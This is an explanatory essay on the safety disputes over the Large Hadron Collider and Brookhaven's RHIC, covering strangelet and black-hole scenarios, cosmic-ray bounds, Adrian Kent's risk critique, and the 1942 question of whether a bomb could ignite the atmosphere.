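# The Large Hadron Collider safety disputes as a precedent for accepting tiny risks to the whole world

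## The collider, the feared disasters and the question of permission

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, is the most powerful particle accelerator ever built. The European Organization for Nuclear Research, or CERN, runs it. Before the machine started in 2008, a few critics warned that its collisions might create microscopic black holes or strangelets (lumps of an exotic kind of matter), and that either could destroy the Earth. Some went to court in the United States and Europe to stop it. CERN's physicists answered with a safety report that found no danger. Judges rejected the challenges, mostly without ruling on the physics, and the collider has since run without any of the feared disasters.

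### The machine

The LHC occupies a circular tunnel about 27 km round and about 100 m below the surface, partly under France, according to Germany's constitutional court, which received one of the complaints (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). Magnets steer two beams of protons round the ring in opposite directions while electric fields push them almost to the speed of light. The beams cross at a few fixed points, where some of the protons collide head-on. CERN (1994) described the result as a tiny fireball that shoots out hundreds of new particles. The energy of the protons' motion turns into the mass of these particles, which were not inside the protons before the collision.

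The design energy of a collision is 14 TeV, seven from each proton. A TeV is a million million electronvolts, which is very little energy in everyday terms. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), written by CERN's safety assessors, compares the collision energy to that of two mosquitoes flying into each other. Unusually, though, all of this energy is concentrated in a space far smaller than an atom. At the design rate, about a billion collisions a second occur in each of the two largest detectors, or roughly 10<sup>17</sup> per detector over the planned life of the experiments. For part of the time the machine collides lead nuclei instead of protons, and the worry about strangelets arose mainly from those runs.

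### Four ways to lose the planet

A collision with two mosquitoes' worth of energy cannot by itself hurt anyone outside the tunnel. In every scenario the critics raised, the collision therefore only starts a process that then draws on something already there, either the Earth's matter or, in one case, empty space itself.

**Strangelets.** Ordinary matter contains two light kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark, in roughly equal numbers. Most theorists who have studied the question expect such a lump, if it can exist at all, to fall apart within about a nanosecond. The worry is about a stable or long-lived strangelet, especially one with a negative charge. A negatively charged strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei, convert them into strange matter, and grow until no ordinary matter remained.

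**Microscopic black holes.** Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make a black hole because gravity between single particles is far too weak. In some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity could become strong enough at very short distances. Physicists expect any black hole so small to vanish at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should lose mass. But Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that no experiment had yet detected this radiation directly. If it did not occur, the critics argued, a slow-moving black hole could settle inside the Earth and swallow it. The complainant in the German case thought the planet might then have less than five years left.

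**Vacuum decay.** The vacuum may not be the lowest-energy state that space can have. If so, a violent enough collision might produce a small bubble of a lower-energy state, which would expand and destroy the Earth and potentially the rest of the Universe. Neither people nor atoms as we know them could exist inside the bubble.

**Magnetic monopoles.** A monopole would be a particle with only one magnetic pole, whereas every known magnet has two. In some theories a monopole can make protons decay without being used up, so it would pass from nucleus to nucleus and release energy at each. Those theories put its mass at 10<sup>15</sup> GeV or more, about seventy billion times the energy of an LHC collision, so for this disaster to happen the monopole would have to be much lighter than those theories predict.

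CERN's *Safety of the LHC* and the longer reports all make the same general reply, known as the cosmic-ray argument. Particles from space have been causing collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's for billions of years, and the Earth and the stars are still there. The argument is stronger for some scenarios than for others, because what a cosmic ray produces usually keeps moving at high speed, while some of what a collider produces may stay on Earth.

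### Who said yes

CERN is a treaty organisation controlled by governments. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote on a Council, to which it can send up to two delegates. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, but a new research programme, or a change to the definition of an existing one, needs two-thirds of all member states. The Council considered the LHC as an addition to CERN's "basic programme", so the two-thirds rule probably applied.

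The margin was never close. In April 1994, 18 of the 19 member states voted for a resolution supporting the collider and one abstained (CERN 1994). The June session ended without a final decision. The Council's president, Hubert Curien, asked the states that were ready to vote to do so, and CERN listed 17 such states. On 16 December 1994 the Council approved construction by consensus. The terms suggest that the delay was about money. France and Switzerland, the host states, promised voluntary extra contributions, and Germany's share of the budget stayed at 22.5 per cent until the end of 1998. The Council planned to build the machine in two stages, with 10 TeV in 2004 and 14 TeV by 2008, so that the member states could pay for it out of a constant budget.

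CERN's draft resolution, *Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project*, refers to the scientific case, the funding and the relevant articles of the Convention, and then adds the LHC to the list of CERN's accelerators. It has no clause on risk to the public, which is what people argued about in 2008. This is not very surprising, because public alarm about colliders began only in 1999, with a machine at Brookhaven in New York. But it means that the one formal act by which governments permitted the LHC cannot easily count as a decision to accept a risk, however small. Only 19 European states took part in that decision. The United States, Japan, Canada, Russia, India and Israel had expressed interest in joining the research but had no vote.

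Someone who disagreed with the Council had few ways to challenge it. The Convention left CERN's legal immunities to agreements with each state. Switzerland and France had already granted theirs, and CERN announced that a Protocol signed in March 2004 provided similar ones in the other member states. According to the text that the UK Government published, CERN has immunity from legal process in the exercise of its official activities. The exceptions include damage from accidents with CERN's motor vehicles, the enforcement of certain arbitration awards, and cases in which the Council waives the immunity. A person who fears that the collider will create a black hole therefore cannot sue CERN over that risk unless the Council agrees to waive the immunity.

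This is why the German complainant, who lived in Zurich, brought her case against Germany rather than CERN. She wanted the courts to order her government to use any means available under international law to limit the collider to energies that older accelerators had already reached.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the confusion in the dispute came from people using the word "safe" when arguing about three different questions. Whether the collider poses any risk at all is a question of physics. How small a risk must be before it is acceptable is a question of values, on which physicists have no special authority. The third question is who may accept a risk for everyone, including people who have never heard of CERN and people not yet born. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence,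 opens with the last two questions and compares the Brookhaven collider and a few other historical cases with the present argument over AI.

If physics can show that the risk is zero, nobody has to set a threshold for acceptable risk or ask permission, which explains much of how the dispute went. Ellis and colleagues gave this kind of answer when they found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC. But if the risk is only very small, or if outsiders have good reason to doubt the proof that it is zero, people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who must give permission, and more physics will not settle those questions.

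A *risk bound* is the highest probability of a disaster that the evidence allows. Suppose that an engineer tests a thousand fuses and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were three in a thousand, she would have seen at least one failure about 95 times in a hundred, because (1 − 0.003)<sup>1000</sup> is roughly 0.05. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below three in a thousand. This is not an estimate of the rate, which may well be zero, but a thousand tests are too few to support a tighter limit at that confidence. A large bound may therefore reflect limited evidence rather than a large danger. Physicists derive bounds in the same way from the survival of the Moon or of distant stars, using natural particle collisions in place of the fuse tests.

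*Expected deaths* are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people comes to a thousand expected deaths. The figure makes it possible to compare a remote catastrophe with the ordinary hazards that regulators deal with, although it is a strange sort of average, since almost always nobody dies but very rarely everybody does. Using an upper bound on the probability instead of an estimate gives only a ceiling on expected deaths.

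### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists had faced a similar question once before, in secret, during wartime. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction through the atmosphere. The scientists also considered nitrogen fusing with the hydrogen in water vapour. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In Compton's later account, which Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* follows, they discussed it beside a lake, where nobody could hear them.

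The surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. It is uncertain how closely it matches what the physicists worked out before the test. In the report, as in any fire, the burning spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The gain comes from nitrogen fusion. The main loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy as light at such temperatures. Air is transparent to that light, so the energy escapes without heating anything nearby. Wherever they lacked data, the three physicists chose the assumption that made ignition more likely, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse practically whenever they touch.

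Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air grew hotter, and at its narrowest, at around a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than fifty metres in radius to that temperature for the reaction to have any chance of sustaining itself, and no bomb then under consideration came close. Collisions between the hot electrons and the light would drain off still more energy. The report's summary, as transcribed in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, begins with the finding that no self-propagating reaction "is likely to be started" and ends by calling a chain reaction in air "impossible". The body of the report ends less firmly, with a remark that the argument was complex, its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and further work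 highly desirable.

The famous figure of about three in a million comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton. As she told it, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out higher than that, but the calculation gave slightly less and the work continued. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he also said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. The same passage misstates the figure as one in three million.

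AI Impacts leans towards Buck's account because Compton lived until 1962 and never disputed it. This is weak evidence, since people often leave magazine articles uncorrected. The calculation in LA-602 counts against her version, because it yields a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and there is no obvious way to derive three in a million from that. However, Bethe may have been more certain in the 1970s than he was at the time, since Wiescher and Langanke write that he estimated the probability as "very low", which does not mean impossible. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Compton did name some limit, in conversation and from memory, and that no calculation ever produced a probability to compare with it.

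If Compton did mean three in a million, his limit allowed for a large expected loss of life. AI Impacts puts it at about 7,000 expected deaths, based on the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, and at 30 million or more if future generations are counted. By Buck's account, Compton weighed the risk against a Nazi victory and thought even a Nazi victory was better than taking a chance of ending mankind.

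No one outside the project had a say, and the public did not know the question existed. A fairly small group of scientists and officials probably settled it among themselves. One of the scientists later complained that the risk had got into a document in Washington, where every so often somebody noticed it and sent the question back down the chain of command. Open argument began only after the war. In March 1946, when the United States had already exploded three atomic bombs, Bethe (1946) wrote about the danger for the *Bulletin* and referred to "much public discussion" of whether such bombs might ignite the atmosphere.

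## 1999–2004: the Brookhaven collider and how small a risk is small enough

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei head-on. Physicists hoped the collisions would briefly melt the protons and neutrons into a plasma of free quarks. In July 1999, with the machine almost ready, *Scientific American* printed an exchange about its dangers. Walter Wagner, who later sued over RHIC, had written in about black holes, and the theorist Frank Wilczek replied. Wilczek argued that no existing accelerator could make a black hole, but he brought up strangelets, which he compared to "ice-9", a substance in science fiction that freezes an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suspected that this comparison had started the alarm. Wilczek had called a strangelet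 disaster "not plausible", but a surge of media inquiries followed, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth" on 18 July, and *New Scientist* followed in August with "Black Hole Ate My Planet".

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to gather the safety arguments into one report: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the machine. All four worked on related physics and had research money from the US Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven. Those ties don't make them wrong, and few people outside the field could have judged the question, but the committee had no specialist in risk and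 no one representing the public.

The committee dealt quickly with two of its three scenarios. Even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would reach only about 10<sup>−22</sup> of the strength needed to form a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that later advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions about this. For vacuum decay, the committee updated a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Cosmic rays have produced roughly 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions between iron nuclei in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup> on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. The limit is weaker for gold, which is much rarer in space, but still only 2 ×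 10<sup>−26</sup>.

Strangelets were harder, and most of the report is about them.

### Four things that would all have to be true

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the committee's report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for a dangerous strangelet and gave reasons to doubt each.

Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. It may exist in the cores of neutron stars, but there the star's weight holds it together. The theory of quarks is well established, but physicists cannot solve it accurately enough to say whether strange matter would survive elsewhere. The committee thought its survival unlikely but not impossible. A small strangelet lodged in ordinary matter would look like an abnormally heavy version of a familiar atom, such as nitrogen with seven times its normal mass. Experimenters had searched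 for such atoms and found none.

A collision could make only very small lumps, and these would also have to last long enough to do harm. Surface adds energy to a lump and makes it less stable, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its size. The committee did not expect lumps lighter than about 10 to 30 protons to hold together. A lump that could shed protons or neutrons would usually do so within a hundred-millionth of a second, before it left the apparatus.

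The strangelet would then need a negative charge. The charges of equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would cancel, but strange quarks are heavier, so a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them and be positive. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, attract electrons and stay in the wall of the machine, behaving like an unusual atom. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but would also tend to pull the strangelet apart.

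A collision would also have to produce a strangelet. Strangelets should be about as fragile as nuclei, and RHIC's collisions are extremely hot and violent. The chance of making one drops steeply with each added unit of mass, and a negatively charged one is even less likely because it needs more strange quarks. The committee believed that older, lower-energy machines, which had already run without incident, had been more likely to make strangelets than RHIC would be. Dar and colleagues calculated that one experiment at CERN, NA50, had gathered as many collisions between lead nuclei as RHIC would produce between gold nuclei in a century.

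If all four conditions did hold, the committee knew of nothing that would stop a negative strangelet from growing. It would pull in a nucleus, absorb part of it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could pull in another nucleus. According to Dar and colleagues, once the strangelet reached about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would be heavy enough to sink through rock to the centre of the Earth. It might eventually leave a ball roughly 100 metres in radius with the mass of the planet.

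The theoretical case is strong because several fairly independent arguments would all have to fail at once, but it gives no probability. "Extremely unlikely" could mean one in a million or one in a trillion trillion, and the difference matters when the whole Earth is at stake. So both groups looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally.

### The Moon as a detector

Cosmic rays, some of them iron nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its surface contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei had collided there about 10<sup>28</sup> times at energies at least as high as those of the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator. If even one of those collisions had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be strange matter.

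But most strangelets made on the Moon would break up before coming to rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris flies onward at high speed and may shatter against other nuclei in the soil. At RHIC the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet could emerge almost stationary. The committee therefore had to assume how fast strangelets emerge. It supposed that they mostly come out with the wreckage of the original nuclei, which leaves a few that are slow relative to the Moon. It considered a range of versions of this model and used the least favourable, in which a lunar strangelet was about a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC.

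Reducing 10<sup>28</sup> collisions by a factor of a million leaves 10<sup>22</sup> effective trials. The Moon still exists, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet in one collision should be no more than about 10<sup>−22</sup>. Multiplying this by RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions gives a limit of 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, or two in a hundred billion, for the whole ten-year run.

This limit holds only if iron can stand in for gold, and if strangelets are at least as easy to make at the AGS's energy as at RHIC's. The committee believed both. Without those assumptions the limit is much weaker, because very heavy nuclei and very energetic ones are both rare in cosmic rays. If only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the limit rises to about one in 100,000. If at least one of the two nuclei must be about as heavy as gold, it is two in a million. If both restrictions apply, the Moon gives no limit.

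Adrian Kent (2000), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the closest match to RHIC's gold-gold collisions would be a collision between two very heavy nuclei, and that the Moon gives no useful limit for those either. If dangerous strangelets were made in any number only in such collisions, none of the committee's Moon limits would hold. Kent was playing devil's advocate and did not claim that gold and iron really differ in this way. He objected that nobody can claim a limit of two in a million without being at least that sure of every assumption behind it, and the committee had not tried to justify such confidence.

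### The stars as a detector

Dar and two colleagues, all at CERN's theory division, had noticed the problem of the speeding debris and built a separate argument to avoid it. They assumed the worst case, in which strangelets appear only in collisions between very heavy nuclei, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only nearly at rest relative to the center of mass of the two nuclei. On those assumptions no strangelet made on the Moon would survive, so the Moon's existence would not show that RHIC was safe. They therefore based their argument on the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which resemble those in a collider.

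A slow strangelet made in this way would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star. The strangelet would then consume the star, and the energy released would look like a supernova. A star like the Sun forms from about 10<sup>57</sup> cubic centimetres of gas. If *p* is the chance that one collision makes a slow strangelet, each such star should contain about 10<sup>16</sup> × *p* of them. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets raised that number by half, so *p* had to be below 10<sup>−19</sup>. Over RHIC's ten years, the chance of making a slow strangelet would then be below two in a hundred million.

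They also considered a strangelet that consumes matter slowly. A star that took billions of years to die would not look like a supernova, but enough such stars would make their galaxy too bright. This gave a weaker limit, about two in a million, for a strangelet that would take a billion years or so to destroy the Earth. They added that the margin for the LHC's planned lead collisions was about 50,000 times smaller and needed more work.

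This argument also has a gap, which the Brookhaven committee acknowledged in its revised report. A strangelet might live longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but for much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. At RHIC it would then have time to come to rest and begin growing, but in space it would fall apart harmlessly before reaching a star. Kent added that a strangelet in space meets mostly hydrogen, and that reactions with hydrogen might leave harmless products even if those with heavier nuclei do not. He also suggested that the recoil from each reaction might speed the strangelet up until it broke.

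Jaffe and colleagues found all this contrived. They conceded that a determined enough pessimist would leave "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. But they also made the best reply to Kent's list, which is that a loophole in a limit does not make the disaster itself more likely. If strangelets turned out to decay after a microsecond, for example, we could infer less about RHIC from the stars, but the four theoretical conditions would be just as hard to meet.

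### One hundred and twenty deaths

Suppose, though, that every assumption holds and the limits are sound. Are they small enough? Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained that nobody seemed to have examined this seriously. Dar and colleagues had called their own limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the number of people then alive:

2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> × 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 120 expected deaths.

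He then did the same with the committee's weakest usable limit, one in 100,000, and got 60,000. The published article gave double that probability. Kent corrected the slip in 2015 after a query from Eric Johnson, a law professor who has written about the collider cases. The table shows the same multiplication for each of the main limits.

| Evidence and assumption | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Ceiling on expected deaths |
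|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, AGS energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars: Dar and colleagues' main limit | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei on iron, AGS energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | no limit | no useful ceiling |

Only the top row falls below one death, and it depends on the most favourable assumptions about how strangelets form.

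De Rújula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His objection has some merit, because for any one person, a chance of two in a hundred million is about the same as an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year, and hardly anyone changes their plans because of that. Kent answered with two premises from standard risk analysis. Losing a billion lives is at least a billion times as bad as losing one, and societies usually prefer a known loss to a gamble with the same average loss. If both are true, a chance of two in a hundred million of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation leak. He guessed that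 most people would put the acceptable number below ten.

That step seems to me the right way to measure the stakes, at least for bystanders who get nothing from the experiment and never agreed to it. Governments approve roads and tunnels that they expect to lead to deaths, but they can usually point to larger and more direct benefits than a better understanding of quarks.

Kent also drew on an official standard, the rules that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board published in 1992 for burying solid radioactive waste. Operators had to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below one in 100,000, and go on reducing it until it fell below one in a million. The most exposed group typically numbers between a few and a few hundred people, and an accident of the relevant kind would usually kill fewer than ten. Kent therefore read the policy as ruling out a yearly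 risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent policy should keep the yearly risk of extinction well below a billionth of one in a million, or 10<sup>−15</sup>. Dar and colleagues' main limit, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, two million times too high. Even the Moon limit in the top row is about 2,000 times too high.

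This comparison is less secure than the figure of 120 deaths, because the British rule protects individuals. On Dar and colleagues' limit, each person would face a yearly risk of two in a billion, five hundred times below the Board's target of one in a million. RHIC fails the test only after Kent turns a rule about the risk to each person into one about the number of people killed. There are good reasons to care about that number, especially when it is everyone, but they are reasons to go beyond the radiation rules.

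Kent had so far counted only people alive at the time. He then supposed that ten billion people, each living a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That adds up to 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, ten million times his earlier number, and lowers the acceptable yearly risk to 10<sup>−22</sup>. Kent called this a crude starting point and admitted that it was unclear who is harmed when future people never exist. But under the Board's guidelines, people living in the future should get at least as much protection as people alive now.

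### A bound is not an estimate

None of these figures means that RHIC was expected to kill 120 people, or anyone. Kent stressed this himself, and added that if current theory is correct, the true risk is exactly zero. He judged a bound by asking whether one would still go ahead if the risk were known to be that high. If not, the bound is not enough on its own, and the case for safety needs other arguments.

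The Brookhaven committee based its case for safety on the four theoretical conditions. The revised report says that the committee members "do not consider these empirical analyses central to the argument for safety". Kent did not dispute the theory. He wrote that the arguments against the existence and production of negative strangelets were generally regarded as convincing, but left open whether they were enough alone. The two sides were therefore closer on the physics than one would expect from the numbers.

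Kent objected to the way the physicists had originally presented their limits. In the October 1999 version, the committee described the Moon limits for two of its less favourable cases as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". One of those limits was then about one in 10,000, more than thirty times the three-in-a-million chance at which, in Pearl Buck's story, Arthur Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb. Bethe told Kent in 2000, through an intermediary, that Compton had made that three-in-a-million figure up "off the top of his head". The committee also wrote that Dar and colleagues' result was a factor of 10<sup>8</sup> below the value "required for the safety of RHIC".

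Careful physicists could write this because they had set their safety requirement at the rate at which RHIC would produce, on average, one dangerous strangelet during its lifetime. They were therefore measuring their margins from a point where disaster was already more likely than not. Dar and colleagues made the same mistake when they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At the highest rate their evidence allowed, RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years, and the chance of at least one in that time would be about 63 per cent.

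Kent later guessed at what had misled the committee. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, then on the weakest of the original Moon limits cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving that is *e*<sup>−10,000</sup>, or effectively zero, so its survival looks overwhelmingly reassuring. But if RHIC has only a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of lunar strangelets drops to one, and the Moon survives with a probability of *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore very strong evidence against a near-certain disaster at RHIC, but hardly any evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk. By the usual 95 per cent standard, all the committee's Moon limits should be about three times weaker than stated.

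After Kent wrote to the committee, it revised the report. It recalculated the Moon limits, which improved by a factor of ten, and removed the phrases about comfortable margins. It also added a disclaimer that "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptible upper limit" on the probability, nor to weigh it against the consequences, and thanked Kent for correspondence on risk analysis. The last paragraph still describes the probability as "negligibly small" on the best physics available, which implies some judgment about how small a risk can be neglected. But the revision relied on the theory for reassurance, whereas the 1999 version had offered the theory and the limits as separate grounds.

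By then, Marburger and others had used the first version to reassure the public, and Kent believed the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of it. RHIC started in 2000. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again on the revised argument or to tell the press that the argument had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

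### Was Kent asking too much?

Some of the people Kent consulted thought that limits like 10<sup>−15</sup> would halt science and much else, but he doubted it. He thought more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have tightened the limits for RHIC considerably. That would have taken time, and he accepted that stricter standards might delay or rule out some experiments. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* observes that a delay at RHIC could also have benefited CERN, so Brookhaven had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to safety.

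Another objection was that humanity already lives with larger risks. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years, and the impact might well kill us all. Under the "asteroid test", an experiment is acceptable if it adds less than this natural risk, which Kent put at roughly 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> a year. Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test, and Kent cites an internal Brookhaven memo of February 2000, addressed to Marburger among others. With Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, RHIC would pass if the threshold were 10<sup>−8</sup> and fail if it were 10<sup>−9</sup>. Kent had little sympathy with the idea. He argued that although everybody now alive will die of something, a factory that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that the extra deaths hardly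 show up in the statistics.

The memo suggests that at least some people close to the decision were looking for a level of risk they could defend as acceptable. The committee's report includes no such level, and the public case for RHIC was still that it posed no danger.

### Putting a price on it

Kent's calculation also left out the experiment's benefits. He conceded that this criticism was partly fair, since even a small chance of a discovery that saved many future lives might outweigh a much smaller chance of catastrophe. But he noted that such an argument would show the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible, and nobody at Brookhaven had argued for RHIC that way.

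Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, used cost-benefit analysis to assess RHIC in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), which also proposed new institutions to review such risks. In this kind of analysis, the analyst multiplies a yearly probability of disaster by a price for human extinction and compares the result with the value of the experiment, but two of these three numbers are more or less invented.

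An example with made-up prices (not Posner's) shows how much the result depends on which upper limit the analyst treats as the actual probability. Suppose that a year of RHIC is worth $100 million more than it costs to run, and that each human life is worth $1 million. The death of six billion people would then be a loss of $6,000 trillion, and the experiment would break even at a yearly risk of about 1.7 in a hundred million. If the risk were as high as Dar and colleagues' limit allows, the expected loss would be $12 million a year, well below the $100 million benefit. If it were as high as the committee's limit of one in 100,000 over ten years, the expected loss would be $6 billion a year, sixty times the benefit.

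Counting future lives makes an even larger difference. With Kent's figure of ten million future people for every person now alive, and the same dollar value on each life, the expected loss at Dar and colleagues' limit rises from $12 million a year to $120 trillion. Even the committee's most favourable Moon limit, two in a hundred billion, would imply a loss of $120 billion a year, and RHIC would fail the cost-benefit test by a factor of more than a thousand. Discounting the future, as economists do with ordinary investments, could lower these figures, but the result would then depend largely on the discount rate. Johnson (2009) discusses the method under the heading "The Cost-Benefit Formula Blows Up" in *The Black Hole Case*.

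## 2003–2008: how CERN's safety case was built and rebuilt

After the scare of 1999, physicists assured the public that no particle collider could make a black hole in the foreseeable future. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the LHC, which CERN was already building, might make black holes under certain assumptions.

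The assumptions were about extra dimensions. In ordinary space, halving the distance between two particles makes the gravity between them four times stronger. If space has two additional dimensions, curled up too tightly for us to notice, then at distances smaller than the curl each halving makes gravity sixteen times stronger. When two quarks collide in the LHC, they could come close enough for gravity to trap them in a black hole. Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, who wrote one of the 2001 papers, predicted that the LHC would make up to about one black hole a second.

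CERN accepted that it needed a new safety study, and the LHC Safety Study Group published one in 2003. The group found no basis for any conceivable threat. Its case on black holes relied on Hawking radiation. A black hole light enough for the LHC to make should last about 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds, far less time than light takes to cross a proton.

A year later William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation, and Ralf Schützhold questioned how general Hawking's result was. Hawking's original calculation traces the outgoing radiation back to the edge of the black hole, where its waves become so short that no established theory describes them. Unruh and Schützhold built a speculative model in which black holes might not radiate, and so might not evaporate. In a 2007 talk, Unruh still called the effect "almost certainly right" despite a "shaky derivation", because something very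 similar happens in models that use sound waves instead of light.

CERN then no longer wanted its whole safety case to depend on Hawking radiation, so it set out to show that the Earth would be safe even if microscopic black holes never evaporated. Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation, but this slightly overstates the change. CERN's assessors still offered it in 2008 as a reason for confidence, along with a simpler argument that if two quarks can merge into a black hole, nothing in quantum mechanics stops the black hole from turning back into quarks.

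Two physicists took this on: Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had co-written the other 2001 paper, and Michelangelo Mangano, a theorist at CERN. Their paper, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), took nine months and ran to about ninety pages. It started from the cosmic-ray argument, which turned out to have a flaw.

### A cosmic ray worth one LHC collision

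Some cosmic rays arrive with far more energy than any accelerator can supply, but they hit stationary targets. The debris has to carry the cosmic ray's momentum forward, so most of the energy goes into that motion instead of into new particles. In the LHC, two protons meet with equal and opposite momentum, so in principle all 14 TeV can go into new particles.

For a very fast proton of energy *E*, the energy left over for making new particles is √(2 × *E* × *mc*²), where *mc*² is the energy stored in the mass of the stationary proton, about 0.938 GeV. To match the LHC, this has to equal 14 TeV, or 14,000 GeV. Solving for *E* gives

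*E* = (14,000 GeV)² ÷ (2 × 0.938 GeV) ≈ 10<sup>8</sup> GeV = 10<sup>17</sup> eV.

A cosmic-ray proton therefore needs more than 7,000 times the energy of an LHC collision to do the same thing. On the figures that Ellis and colleagues use, a cosmic ray of at least 10<sup>17</sup> eV hits each square kilometre of the Earth about every half hour. Over 4.5 billion years this comes to more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> hits for the whole Earth, compared with about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors. The Earth has already been through the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10<sup>31</sup>.

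These totals treat the cosmic rays as protons. An iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so it needs 56 times as much energy as a proton to produce an equally energetic collision. Giddings and Mangano considered the case in which all the cosmic rays were iron. Even then, by their slightly lower count, the Earth would have had about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> suitable collisions, more than a thousand times as many as the LHC would produce.

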